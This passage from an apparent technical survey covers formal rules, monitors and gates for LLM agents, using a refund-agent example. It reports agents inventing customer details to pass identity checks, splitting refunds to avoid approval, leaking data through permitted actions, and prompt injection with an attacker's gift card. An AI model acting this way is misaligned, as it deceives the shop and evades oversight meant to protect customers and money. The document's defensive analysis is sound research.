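R1 is a convenient example because one service holds one number, but some agent tasks have nothing comparable. Barke and Murali describe a coding agent that starts several sub-agents to refactor related functions, reorganising the code without changing what it does. The sub-agents may go through the repository in different orders, so one may have renamed a function while another is still editing code that uses the old name. The condition "the program compiles" is true before the work and should be true after it, but it can be false for most of the time in between. A weaker condition, such as "the program compiles or somebody is still editing", holds throughout but permits almost anything.

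Barke and Murali suggest recording events instead. Each sub-agent commits its changes to a log, and the rule governs the order of the entries, for example by requiring a changed function to come before the functions that call it. Barke and Murali still find state-based languages such as TLA+ attractive where they apply, because the tools are good, but they think action-based formalisms offer more for coordination among agents that divide up work as they go.

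The history of TLA+ offers an argument on the other side. *TLA+ in Practice and Theory* quotes Lamport's recollection of colleagues who spent days trying to specify a simple queue, in which the first item to enter is the first to leave. They listed properties of its behaviour over time and argued about whether the list was sufficient. The same queue takes only a few lines as a state machine. The state is a sequence, "put" adds an item at one end, and "get" removes one from the other. A list of rules about events can always be missing one, and a missing rule is harder to notice than a gap in a description of how the system works.

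The two approaches also overlap, because a TLA+ specification can have the log as one of its variables, and the rule about the order of commits is then an invariant of the log. The refactoring example rules out a useful invariant only for the repository's files.

### Two records of one run

Moving to events raises the question of which record is correct. Barke and Murali's rule against acquiring a resource twice without a release in between gives opposite verdicts on these two logs, which record the same loan of a resource from a parent agent to a sub-agent:

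| Entry | Log 1 | Log 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Parent acquires | Parent acquires |
| 2 | Parent releases | Sub-agent acquires |
| 3 | Sub-agent acquires | Sub-agent releases |
| 4 | Sub-agent releases | Parent releases |

Log 2 breaks the rule at its second entry, but neither log is false. The parent stopped using the resource when handing it over, which supports log 1, but remained responsible for it until the end, which supports log 2.

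R1 has the same problem around midnight. Suppose the agent requests a $300 refund at 23:58 on Monday, the bank completes it at 00:03 on Tuesday, and the agent refunds the same customer another $300 that afternoon. A log of requests records $300 on each day, but a log of completed payments records $600 on Tuesday, which violates R1.

Barke and Murali conclude that the method for turning a real run into a log needs its own careful definition. Moon and Varshney partly provide one, since their proof explicitly relates the abstract machine's events to those of the detailed machine. But they assume the relation between the detailed machine's events and what actually happens outside it.

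Payments are fairly simple to handle. The service that moves the money writes the log, and R1 refers to the entries in that log. The shop still has to decide which timestamp counts, but only once. Responsibility for a borrowed resource is harder to handle, because no component observes when that responsibility passes from one agent to another. A cautious monitor could allow a run only if the rule holds in every plausible log, but this would stop some harmless runs.

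### What the vocabulary leaves out

A rule can restrict only what its vocabulary can describe. Barke and Murali's email agent leaks a password between reading a message and answering it, but still obeys a rule about reading and answering because the vocabulary has no event for the leak. Similarly, the refund agent could give a customer $500 in refunds and then use a tool called `issue_voucher` to add a $400 voucher. R1 would still hold, since a voucher doesn't change the total of refunds.

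Barke and Murali propose that the system block every action that nobody has expressly allowed, a policy security engineers call default-deny. The email agent would have permission only to read and answer mail, so an attempt to send the password by another route would fail. Default-deny is a sensible starting point for any agent that handles money or secrets.

This remedy is only partial because it controls which actions happen, not everything an allowed action does. An agent that writes the password into its reply has used only the two permitted actions, so the specification has to cover the contents of the message to catch this. A similar problem arises with the voucher tool if the shop has allowed it for birthday offers.

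The underlying difficulty is what AI researchers have called the frame problem since the 1960s. A description of an action has to cover both what changes and what stays the same, and the list of things that stay the same has no obvious end. The `Reserve` step above includes `UNCHANGED paid` because TLA+ would otherwise allow `paid` to take any value after a reservation. Such a line is easy to write for two variables, but nobody can list everything in a shop's database that each of forty tools leaves unchanged.

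The effect of forgetting such a line depends on the formalism. In TLA+, the proof of R1 fails, so the author knows to look for a mistake. A monitor that updates its total only when it sees a refund event instead treats anything unmentioned as having no effect. If the payment service starts adding a $10 apology to late refunds without logging it, the monitor's total is wrong from then on, and nothing flags the error. The PocketFlow proof relies on the same type of assumption, effect exclusivity, which means that nothing outside the interface changes anything that matters.

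### History in extra variables

An invariant concerns one state at a time, and R2 concerns the past: no refund before the return has arrived and the customer has confirmed. One can still write R2 as an invariant by giving the state a memory. Let `received[o]` become true when the return for order *o* arrives and `confirmed[o]` when the customer confirms, and let both stay true from then on. R2 is then

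$$\forall o:\; \mathit{refunded}[o] \Rightarrow (\mathit{received}[o] \wedge \mathit{confirmed}[o])$$

If the agent refunds too early, `refunded[o]` is true in some state while one of the others is false, so the order of events shows up in the states.

The variable `received[o]` records that the parcel once arrived, which the order's current status may no longer show. Suppose the invariant read the status instead, and the warehouse sent the tablet on to a repair shop and changed the status from "received" to "in repair". The invariant would then fail, weeks after a proper refund. Lamport's book calls variables of this sort history variables and has a section on them.

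More realistic versions of R2 need more memory. If the customer confirms a refund of $100 and the agent then raises it to $127, the old confirmation shouldn't count, so the variable must store the amount. One of Barke and Murali's example rules says that a confirmation token must match an earlier request and may be used at most once, which requires a growing set of used tokens.

In principle, this approach can turn every safety property into an invariant: one variable stores the whole trace so far, and the invariant is that this trace contains no violation. But such an invariant is no easier to understand than the original rule, and usually harder. A manager who reads the invariant for R2 cannot tell whether it is right without also checking every step that sets `received` and `confirmed`. With temporal logic, the author can write "once in the past" directly and let the tool keep track of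 past events.

### The agent that does nothing

A shop can satisfy R1, like any prohibition, by switching the agent off. This follows from the proof rule, since any invariant is true in the initial state and a system that never leaves that state can't break it. The three PocketFlow rules would also hold for a framework that rejected every action.

Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much useful work an agent still completes when a verifier blocks unsafe actions. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two fairly small open models on the customer-service tasks of τ-bench, in 2,970 runs. In the basic design, the model's tool calls ran without review. In the design with the strictest checks, a verifier that had the company's policy examined each proposed action first and could send it back with a reason. The verifier was the same language model in another role,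 not a fixed program. After three rejections in one turn, the system accepted the agent's last proposal anyway, though this happened in only 28 runs.

A run counted as a safe success if it reached the right final state without violating policy. Three things counted as violations: changing something before verifying the customer's identity, carrying out an irreversible transaction without explicit confirmation, and using made-up data such as an invented customer number.

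| Model and domain | Successes without verifier | Safe successes without verifier | Successes with verifier | Safe successes with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

This experiment produced the figures in the survey by Dantas and colleagues. The verifier blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed under 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Safe successes were just as rare without the verifier, so the table does not support the conclusion that blocking ruined the agents' work. With the verifier, safe successes stayed at zero in one setting and rose in three, mostly by less than the margin of error.

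Dantas and colleagues go further than the data when they list the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR", where SSR is the rate of safe successes. Blocked agents may well look for other unsafe routes, as the survey suggests, but the clearest example in the original paper comes from an agent with no verifier. A customer declined to give identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The test environment accepted the invented details and gave the agent access to the account, and the run counted as a success although the agent had never established the customer's identity.

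The 94% figure is for one model in one domain, GPT-OSS-20B in retail, and it seems inconsistent with the other results there. Almost all of that model's retail successes under the verifier still contained a violation, and the violations were overwhelmingly made-up identifiers. The figure may leave out most of these because the verifier did not recognise them. Sah and colleagues say that a verifier which only reads text struggles to establish where an identifier came from. A program that compares each identifier with earlier tool results would do better, and they recommend one.

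The verifier's drawbacks are better established. Agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as those without one. In nearly 85% of interventions, the agent failed to find a safe alternative. In one successful case, an agent tried to change a flight without checking the customer's identity. After the verifier flagged this, the agent asked for a passport number and completed the task properly.

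Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding as "Very Low", the bottom of their scale, which means that the true figures are likely to differ substantially. They cite the lack of replication and the reliance on a single benchmark. The models tested are a further reason for caution, because rates near zero are not typical of current models. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8 passed between 61% and 66% of cases, even though an agent had to meet every condition of the test to pass, including the evidence required before a consequential action. The tasks are different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

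Enforcement can raise the rate of compliant successes. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that checks formal rules while the model is generating its next action and makes it backtrack when that action would break a rule. With Qwen3-32B, the agent completed 53.3% of retail tasks while complying with the policy, compared with 25.5% without restrictions. That system steers the model towards a permitted action, whereas the verifier rejected finished proposals and left the model to find an alternative. This could explain much of the difference in their results, although nobody has compared the two on the same tasks.

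### Contracts that list acceptable outcomes

Since an invariant cannot require an agent to achieve anything, the specification must also describe success. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) proposes contracts that include both invariants and a description of success. A contract has five parts: the conditions and evidence that must be in place, the request, a class of acceptable outcomes, a procedure for grading runs, and limits on matters such as cost and time. The acceptable outcomes can include a full resolution, an answer that states what the agent could not establish, and a transfer to a human. Any of them satisfies the contract, whatever sequence of tool calls produced it. An agent that does nothing fails because doing nothing is not an acceptable outcome.

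R7 needs this kind of refinement. It requires the agent to settle or escalate every valid claim, so an agent that escalates all of them satisfies it, although the shop might as well have hired only managers. Song's answer is to put every run into one of five classes, which for the refund agent could look like this:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Prohibited action | The agent refunds $127 before the parcel arrives |
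| Incorrect conclusion | It tells the customer that the order can't be refunded, although it can |
| Avoidable abstention | It passes the claim to a manager with the return and the confirmation both on record |
| Appropriate abstention | The warehouse system is down, and the agent explains that it can't check the return yet |
| Correct resolution | It checks the return and the confirmation, then pays |

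The shop tolerates no prohibited actions and sets a limit on the rate of avoidable abstentions. An agent that escalates everything would exceed that limit and fail.

The contract must distinguish missing evidence from evidence that something is absent in order to tell the two kinds of abstention apart. The agent has no confirmed return if the parcel has not arrived or if the warehouse database did not respond, but only the first is a fact about the parcel. Song requires each lookup to have a status, such as a value found, no match, an error, or out-of-date data, and forbids the agent to treat an error as a "no".

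Song offers no proofs and no controlled experiment, and one of the two case studies is invented. Part of the grading relies on a language model, which will sometimes misclassify whether an abstention was avoidable. Because the contract applies to one run at a time, it can miss what happens to a claim over several conversations. On order 4821, the agent could correctly report every week that it was still waiting for the warehouse's confirmation, and each run would count as an appropriate abstention even though the customer still would not have received the $127.

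## Rules about order, data and amounts

R2 forbids a refund before the return has arrived and the customer has confirmed. An invariant needs history variables to record whether these events have happened. Temporal logic lets an author state the rule without those variables, and a program can work out what to record from the formula.

### Temporal operators

Pnueli's linear temporal logic, or LTL, evaluates formulas at positions in a run. "Linear" means that a run is a single line of events, with no branches for what might have happened instead. A simple formula such as *refund* is true at a position if the event there is a refund. Operators then look forwards or backwards from that position:

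| Operator | True at position *i* if |
|---|---|
| **G** φ ("always") | φ is true at *i* and at every later position |
| **F** φ ("eventually") | φ is true at *i* or at some later position |
| **Y** φ ("previous") | there is a position before *i*, and φ is true there |
| **O** φ ("once") | φ is true at *i* or at some earlier position |
| φ **S** ψ ("since") | ψ was true at some position up to *i*, and φ has been true at every position after that one, including *i* |

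Pnueli's first version had only future operators, and later work added the past ones. Past operators do not make it possible to state any new rules about whole runs, but they often make formulas shorter and closer to the way people phrase policies. They also suit gates, because if a formula consists of **G** followed by a condition that uses only past operators, a monitor can check each event from the record it already has.

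LTL originally described runs that never end, but an agent's session usually ends. On a finite trace, the later positions stop at the last event, so **F** φ is false if φ has not happened by then. If φ has not happened but the session is still running, **F** φ could still become true. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* presents Agent-C, a system that handles this by adding an artificial event to mark the end. Until that event, a trace complies if at least one way of continuing and ending it satisfies the rules. Requiring every continuation to satisfy them would be too strict, because an agent that has followed the rules so far could still break them later.

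### Formalising R2

A first attempt at R2 is

$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl(\mathit{refund} \rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\mathit{received} \wedge \mathbf{O}\,\mathit{confirmed}\bigr)$$

In words, whenever a refund happens, the shop has at some point received the return and the customer has at some point confirmed.

The trouble with "once" is that it stays true forever. Suppose the warehouse opens the parcel, finds a different tablet inside, and reopens the return. The shop did once receive a parcel, so the formula still permits the refund. The "since" operator repairs this:

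$$\mathbf{G}\,\bigl(\mathit{refund} \rightarrow (\neg\mathit{reopened}\ \mathbf{S}\ \mathit{received}) \wedge \mathbf{O}\,\mathit{confirmed}\bigr)$$

The shop must now have received the return and not reopened it since. If the customer later sends the right tablet, the condition becomes true again, because the shop has not reopened the return since receiving that tablet.

This version still does not mention which order the events belong to, so the arrival of one parcel could justify a refund on another. To prevent this, the events need arguments. Let *o* be an order and *a* an amount, and let *paid*(*o*) be true when the agent refunds any amount on order *o*. R2 becomes

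$$\forall o, a:\; \mathbf{G}\,\bigl(\mathit{refund}(o,a) \rightarrow (\neg\mathit{reopened}(o)\ \mathbf{S}\ \mathit{received}(o)) \wedge \mathbf{Y}\,(\neg\mathit{paid}(o)\ \mathbf{S}\ \mathit{confirmed}(o,a))\bigr)$$

The last part requires a confirmation of this exact amount on this order, with no refund on the order since, so each confirmation permits only one refund. Without the **Y**, the check for earlier refunds would include the current one, and the formula would forbid every refund.

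The following trace shows why each revision matters. The last three columns give the value of a condition after each event.

| Step | Event | Received and not reopened since, ignoring order numbers | Received and not reopened since, order 4821 | Unused confirmation of $127, order 4821 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | received(4821) | true | true | false |
| 2 | confirmed(4821, 127) | true | true | true |
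| 3 | reopened(4821) | false | false | true |
| 4 | received(5160) | true | false | true |

If the agent refunds $127 on order 4821 immediately after step 2, the trace is good, because both conditions for that order are true. The formula forbids a second refund of the same amount after that, because the first refund used up the confirmation.

If the agent instead waits until after step 4, the trace is bad, but only the third formula rejects it. The first accepts it because both events happened once. The second accepts it because the arrival of order 5160 hides that the warehouse reopened order 4821.

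A monitor does not have to reread the trace to reach these verdicts. It can update each "since" from its previous value:

$$(\varphi\ \mathbf{S}\ \psi)_i = \psi_i \vee \bigl(\varphi_i \wedge (\varphi\ \mathbf{S}\ \psi)_{i-1}\bigr)$$

For the first condition, the monitor stores one bit per order. These bits serve the same purpose as history variables, but their update rule comes from the formula, so developers can't forget to write it.

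### The formula for R7

R7 requires the agent to settle or escalate every valid claim, so its formula looks forwards. For a claim *c*, it is

$$\forall c:\; \mathbf{G}\,\bigl(\mathit{valid}(c) \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,(\mathit{settled}(c) \vee \mathit{escalated}(c))\bigr)$$

R2 and R7 have very common forms. In 1999, Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett published a survey of more than 500 specifications written for checking hardware and software. Most fitted a small catalogue of patterns, such as "absence" (something never happens), "precedence" (one thing happens only after another) and "response" (one thing always leads to another). R2 is a precedence rule with extra conditions, and R7 is a response rule, the most common pattern in the survey. A language for agents probably needs good support for these few patterns more than it needs unusual operators, although none of the surveyed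 specifications were about language models.

Some evidence from agents suggests that order matters in practice. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested a gate on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench. Of the 1,702 calls the gate stopped, 411 were missing a required earlier step, such as authenticating the customer or looking up the order.

LTL handles order better than amounts. Its formulas can compare the amount in a refund with the amount in a confirmation, but they can't add up a series of refunds. The daily limit in R1 therefore needs either a counter in the language or a total that another component keeps.

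### R2 in four agent languages

Several research groups have built languages for rules about agents' tool calls. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, use rules with a trigger, a list of predicates and an enforcement. Their example makes an agent ask the user before it transfers money to anyone outside the family. Half of R2 could read:

```
rule @return_not_received
trigger issue_refund
check
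  !return_received
enforce
  stop
end
```

The other half needs a second rule, because either missing condition should stop a refund, but AgentSpec applies an enforcement only if all the listed predicates are true. An enforcement can stop the agent, ask the user, make the model re-examine its plan, or run a preset action. The rule is easy to read, but the language has no operators for past events, so someone has to program `return_received` separately and handle reopened returns and order numbers in that code.

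Agent-C relates pairs of calls. Its predicate `Before` takes a call, a condition on when the rule applies, an earlier call that must have happened, and a condition that connects the two:

```
Before(issue_refund(order=o1, amount=a1), True,
       confirm_refund(order=o2, amount=a2),
       o1 == o2 && a1 == a2)
```

This binds the order and the amount directly. Agent-C has no "since" predicate, so the simplest way to handle a reopened return is to look up its current status, which the language allows through functions that the tools' developers provide for reading stored data. Chained rules can also forbid more than their authors intend. To require "confirmation, then a manager's check, then the refund", an author might write that the refund needs an earlier check and the check needs an earlier confirmation. The second rule would then also forbid managers to check orders for any other reason.

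Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, take the opposite approach and list the permitted sequences of calls. Their policies are regular expressions, a notation for patterns in sequences, in which a dot means "followed by" and `@` stores the details of a call under a name:

```
get_return(order=4821)@ret
  . confirm_refund(order=4821)@ok
  . issue_refund(order=4821, amount=PREDICATE(may_pay))
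```

Here `may_pay` is a Python function that checks the status in `ret` and compares the proposed amount with the one in `ok`. Other operators allow choices, repetition, and two subtasks whose steps may interleave. The agent may make only the calls that the expression provides for, so it cannot call a voucher tool that nobody thought about.

A language model writes a new Sapien policy for each task from the user's request. This makes sense for a personal assistant, whose user decides what it should do. In the shop, however, the user is the customer, who should not set the refund rules, so the shop would have to supply R2 itself.

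LeanGuard, the gate that Sankar and colleagues tested, is closest to the LTL formula. It has operators for "previous", "once" and "since", and can restrict each to events about one customer, conversation or resource. Its rules are permits, requirements and prohibitions, and it allows a call only if at least one permit applies, every applicable requirement is met, no prohibition applies, and every part of the check runs without error. Because of the last condition, LeanGuard, like Song's contracts, does not treat missing data as a "no". It denies the refund if it cannot determine whether the warehouse has reopened the return.

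The policies are written in Lean, a programming language in which programmers can also prove theorems about their code. Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of their policy language separately from the program that evaluates it, and proved that the program's results always match the definition. LeanGuard records a payment as sent before it calls the payment service. The customer's confirmation then counts as used even if the service doesn't respond, so the agent can't try again and pay twice.

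| Language | What a rule can refer to | When the check happens | Main result its developers report |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | The triggering event and anything a custom predicate looks up | At the trigger, for example before an action | Stopped over 90% of unsafe code executions |
| Agent-C | Arguments, earlier results and stored data | While the model generates a call | Full compliance with its rules on τ-bench |
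| Sapien | Arguments and results of earlier calls | Before each call | Ruled out 93–95% of attacks on one test and 62–85% on another |
| LeanGuard | Stored data, earlier events and unused confirmations | Before each call | No forbidden call went through on τ²-bench |

For each proposed call, Agent-C uses a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true, to look for a compliant continuation. If the solver finds none, Agent-C discards the call. Agent-C can backtrack within a call only if it has access to the model's internal probabilities. Commercial providers usually do not expose these, so Agent-C has to ask for the whole call again. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the agent completed 42.1% of retail tasks with backtracking and 36.5% when it had to repeat whole calls. Repeating whole calls also took about two-thirds more output.

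### Conformance and safety

The results in the table look stronger than they are, because each system is partly judged by its own rules. Agent-C's 100% is the clearest case. Its developers translated the τ-bench policies into formulas, blocked every call that violated a formula, and then counted violations of the policies. Agent-C also scored zero for harm on 34 adversarial tasks, but its developers defined harm as both breaking the policy and completing the attacker's goal, so any agent that never breaks the policy would score zero.

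Without Agent-C, and with the policy only in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy on 93% of ordinary retail tasks. On 17 adversarial ones, it followed the policy in 24% and completed the attacker's goal in 29%. Enforcement did not make the model less useful on ordinary retail tasks, as the share it completed within policy rose from 76.5% to 80.5% with Agent-C. AgentSpec did worse than Agent-C in this study, with 84% compliance on retail tasks for one model, but Agent-C's developers also wrote the AgentSpec rules, so the difference may come from the rules rather than the language.

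One of Agent-C's formulas shows how a system can conform to its rules and still be unsafe. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The formula is

```
state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true
  || contains(payment, "gift_card")
```

The second line accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", without checking whose card it is, though the developers call the translation faithful. Unless the refund tool checks this itself, an attacker's gift card would pass. This worry is realistic because the opening example in *LEANGUARD* is an injected instruction that uses an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard blocks that call partly because its rules require the card to be on the customer's account.

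LeanGuard's results leave a similar gap. On τ²-bench, agents without the gate made at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 episodes. With the gate they made none. A language model that judged the episodes against the original prose policy still flagged 6.5% of those with the gate, compared with 9.7% without. Some of these flags were the judge's mistakes, but others involved requirements that nobody had formalised. Another language model decided whether the simulated customer had confirmed, and it sometimes got this wrong. The proof guarantees that LeanGuard evaluates *confirmed* correctly in the formula, but not that the customer actually agreed.

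On τ²-bench, the gate slightly reduced the share of tasks that agents completed, from 72.7% to 70.9%, when it explained each refusal. When it refused calls without explanation, agents completed 68.9%. Sankar and colleagues also used Lean to search for small corrections to the refused calls. For 88 of the 252 calls refused because of their arguments, the search found a provably permitted alternative, most often by redirecting a refund to the original payment method. They ran this search after the experiment, so nobody knows yet how agents would respond to the suggestions.

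In a second test, LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%. Much of this protection came from the researchers' decision to let the agents only read data, which also cut their success rate on ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%.

Tiffany and colleagues used a method that depends less on the behaviour of one model. They assumed that an attacker already controls the agent completely, and checked whether any sequence of calls that the policy permits would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a collection of short tasks, Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks, while a plain list of permitted tools ruled out 83–87%. The difference was larger on Toolathlon, where tasks are longer and attacks use tools that the task itself needs. Sapien ruled out 65% of the full set of 212 attacks there, and the list ruled out 32%. This is good evidence that adding rules about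 order and data to access rules prevents more attacks. Most of the remaining attacks work through the content of a message or file, so no rule about the order of calls can stop them.

### What a gate can enforce

Better formulas would close some of these gaps, but others come from the gate itself. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) proves which policies a gate can enforce when actions are irreversible, assuming the gate can evaluate every predicate without error. Enforcing a policy here means never letting a violation through and never interfering with a compliant run. Without the second requirement, a gate that blocks everything would enforce every prohibition.

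By Ray's theorem, a gate can enforce a policy exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate's memory can recognise which finite traces are free of violations. The gate can then follow the trace in its memory and refuse any action that would complete a violation.

The proof in the other direction relies on the gate having no access to future actions. Suppose a policy is not a safety property. Then some infinite run violates it even though every finite beginning of that run has a compliant continuation. Suppose an agent proposes the actions of this run one by one. At each step, the actions so far, including the proposed one, are also the beginning of a compliant run, so the gate has to allow the proposed action. It therefore allows the entire run, which violates the policy.

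Under the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", the gate can make a mistake whether it blocks or allows a payment the agent proposes. If it blocks the payment, the customer might have confirmed a minute later, so the gate will have interfered with a run that would have satisfied the rule. If it allows the payment, the customer may never confirm, and the money will already have been sent.

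Schneider proved the original version of this result for monitors that watch a program and can only stop it. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied edit automata, monitors that can also hold actions and release them later. An edit automaton can enforce the payment rule by queuing each payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate in Ray's sense must decide about each action when the agent proposes it, so it has no queue. Letting the gate replace actions with others does not enlarge the class of policies it can enforce, though it may make the agent more useful.

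A developer can sometimes get around this limit by changing the tools. If the developer splits the payment tool into one call that reserves the money and another that pays it out, the rule can become "pay out only after a confirmation". The new rule is a safety property, and a gate can enforce it.

R7 is harder to enforce because the agent violates it by failing to act, and a gate can only respond to actions. Adding a deadline does not solve this. "The agent settles or escalates every valid claim within 14 days" is a safety property, but the violation occurs when the fourteenth day ends, and there is no action for a gate to block. Another component has to keep a timer and escalate the claim itself. A specification language should therefore let authors name the component that acts when a deadline approaches, and should not present the gate as enforcing such a rule.

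The existing languages also have this limit, though it is not always obvious. Agent-C's `After` predicate can require an agent to close every file it opens. If the agent opens a file and then ends the session, Agent-C marks the ending as an error, but the file stays open. Agent-C's guarantee covers only runs that end without this error. Sapien permits any call that could be part of an allowed sequence. A policy could require an agent to press a toggle an even number of times so that the setting ends up unchanged, a rule LTL cannot express. But an agent that presses the toggle once and stops has made only permitted calls. Tiffany and colleagues say plainly that their system provides safety and not liveness.

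The theorem's condition on memory also matters in practice. A gate that stores only the last ten orders cannot enforce R2 in a shop with eleven open returns. For the eleventh, it must either block a refund that may be due or allow one that may be too early. Ray therefore models a gate's memory as a fixed set of states, a fixed number of stored values, and a separate set of counters for each key, such as each customer. The number of keys can grow with the shop.

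### Checking a rule set before it runs

Developers also want to find mistakes in a rule set before they use it. A basic check is whether any sequence of actions could break the rules. If none could, the rules forbid nothing, perhaps because someone misspelled a tool's name. The empty template field in the PocketFlow proof was this kind of mistake.

Ray shows that no program can perform this check for every rule set if the language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to simulate any computer program, as Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s. One can therefore translate any program into a rule set in which each action carries out the next instruction and a violation occurs if and only if the program halts. Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide whether a program halts, so no general method can decide whether the rules can be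 broken.

Such rules are still easy to enforce, because the gate only has to carry out one instruction at a time, but it becomes impossible to predict whether a violation can ever occur. Counters that go down are also quite natural in a shop. For example, store credit rises with returns and falls with purchases.

Ray then describes a more limited language in which the check is always possible. Its counters never decrease, a rule can compare a counter only with a fixed number, and each customer's counters depend only on actions that concern that customer. Three simplifications then make the problem finite:

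- With a limit of $500, the check does not need to distinguish between totals above the limit, because a total that has passed it never comes back. In whole dollars, the values from 0 to 500 and one value for "over" are enough.
- The check can examine a single customer. Since customers do not affect each other's counters, some customer can exceed the limit exactly if one customer alone can.
- The check can examine each rule separately, because no rule depends on another rule's counters.

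The problem is then in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. The time may still grow exponentially. The number 500 takes only three digits to write but creates 502 cases, and with several counters the numbers of cases multiply. The program can explore these cases while storing only the current one and a count of its steps.

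This limited language can express spending caps, quotas, authentication before access, and bans on sending anything after a user revokes permission. It also appears able to express R2's condition on returns, because that condition depends only on events about the same order. It can express daily limits without resetting any counter, since each combination of customer and date can have its own counter. The date has to come from a clock that the agent can't influence.

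Ray's result does not apply to some ordinary rules. For example, "The total refunded on an order never exceeds the price paid" compares a counter with a number that differs from order to order. Comparing two counters with each other can make the check impossible again, because the difference between them can go down even if both only go up. Ray's proofs are on paper, and a program that compares the simplified counters with the real ones has tested only small cases.

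A language designer has to choose between expressing more rules and being able to check them in advance. Sapien accepts arbitrary Python functions as predicates, so no general method can check its rules in advance. LeanGuard supports proofs of theorems about individual rules, but nothing guarantees that a proof will be found. A reasonable compromise is to give caps, quotas and simple ordering rules their own restricted notation, and to have the tools flag any rule that the notation can't express. The tools could then check most of the shop's payment rules automatically, and the rule writer would know which ones need testing or a proof by hand.

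## Permissions, duties and delegated authority

R3 requires a manager's approval for refunds above $200, including those issued by a sub-agent. A gate can easily check the amount, but it is harder to establish who approved the refund, whether the approval has already been used, and whether the sub-agent had any right to act on it.

### What access-control languages decide

Companies already write rules about who may do what, and several languages exist for the purpose. Two of the best known are Cedar, from Amazon, and Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent project. A policy engine receives a request with a principal (the person or program that wants to act), an action and a resource, and returns a decision. R3 could look like this in Cedar:

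```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issueRefund",
  resource
)
when { context.amount > 200 }
unless { context.managerApproved };
```

In Cedar, a `forbid` that applies overrides every permission, so this rule still binds an agent that has a broad right to issue refunds. But the engine takes the value of `managerApproved` from the software that sends the request. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, describe the Cedar-based authorisation on Amazon's agent platform as stateless, because it evaluates each action without using any record of earlier ones. The shop's own code therefore has to determine whether a manager approved this refund, which is most of what R3 covers.

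### Authority along a chain of agents

A request of this kind has one principal. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that having only one loses information when agents delegate. If a manager instructs a lead agent and the lead agent instructs a sub-agent, most engines check only one of the three, usually the latest caller. This can lead to the confused deputy problem, an old security problem in which someone gets a program with more authority than they have to use it on their behalf. For example, an agent that only answers questions could ask the billing agent for a refund, and a gate that checked only the billing agent's rights would allow it.

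Tallam's remedy is to treat the principal as the whole chain. Each link *i* has a set *Kᵢ* of things it may do and a time limit. A delegate's set must be contained in the delegator's, and the authority that counts is the intersection

$$K^* = \bigcap_{i=0}^{n} K_i, \qquad K_{i+1} \subseteq K_i$$

where each *Kᵢ* includes only rights that have not expired. For example:

| Link | May issue | Received at | Valid for |
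|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Any refund | 09:00 | 8 hours |
| Lead agent | Refunds up to $200 | 10:00 | 60 minutes |
| Sub-agent | Refunds up to $150 on order 4821 | 10:50 | 60 minutes |

The sub-agent may refund $127 on order 4821 at 10:55 but not at 11:05, because the lead agent's authority ended at 11:00. The intersection is needed to stop the sub-agent at 11:00. Tallam also requires that a delegate's time limit be no longer than the delegator's, but both limits are 60 minutes, so that condition alone would let the sub-agent continue until 11:50.

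Revocation is weaker in this design. Each link keeps the rights that the delegator held when delegating, so if the manager loses the right to approve refunds at noon, agents further down the chain keep that right until it expires. Tallam limits the damage by forbidding open-ended delegation and making long-running agents renew their authority at intervals. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) presents AgentBound, which checks on each request that the delegation is still fresh. Checking every request seems better for payments, where even one refund after the revocation is a loss.

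Authority that can only shrink creates a difficulty for R3. Suppose the manager approves a $350 refund on order 5160, but the lead agent's limit is $200. Raising the limit would expand the agent's authority, which Tallam's model rejects as malformed. Kaul and colleagues similarly let an approval satisfy a requirement but never extend what the agent may do. The shop could instead authorize the agent from the start to issue larger refunds, but only when an approval exists for the same order and amount. Or the manager could start a new chain that delegates exactly one refund of $350 on order 5160. The second design is safer because the larger authority does not exist until the manager creates it, but it requires a system that lets managers issue such credentials.

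An approval should also work only once, like the customer's confirmation in R2. If there are several sub-agents, the payment service must check an approval and mark it as used in a single step, for the same reason as with the daily limit.

An agent can also avoid needing approval. It might split a $360 refund into two of $180. Marín and Chaudhary describe a similar fraud, in which five transfers of $4,800 to one destination each look normal. R3 should therefore apply to the total refunded on an order. In Tallam's example, an agent needs approval for external email, so it invites an outsider to a meeting and puts the details in the invitation. Tallam requires approval for the capability "transmit externally" instead of for the email tool. The shop could do the same with "give a customer money or credit", which would cover the voucher tool, provided somebody labels every tool correctly.

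### Following an approval from one agent to another

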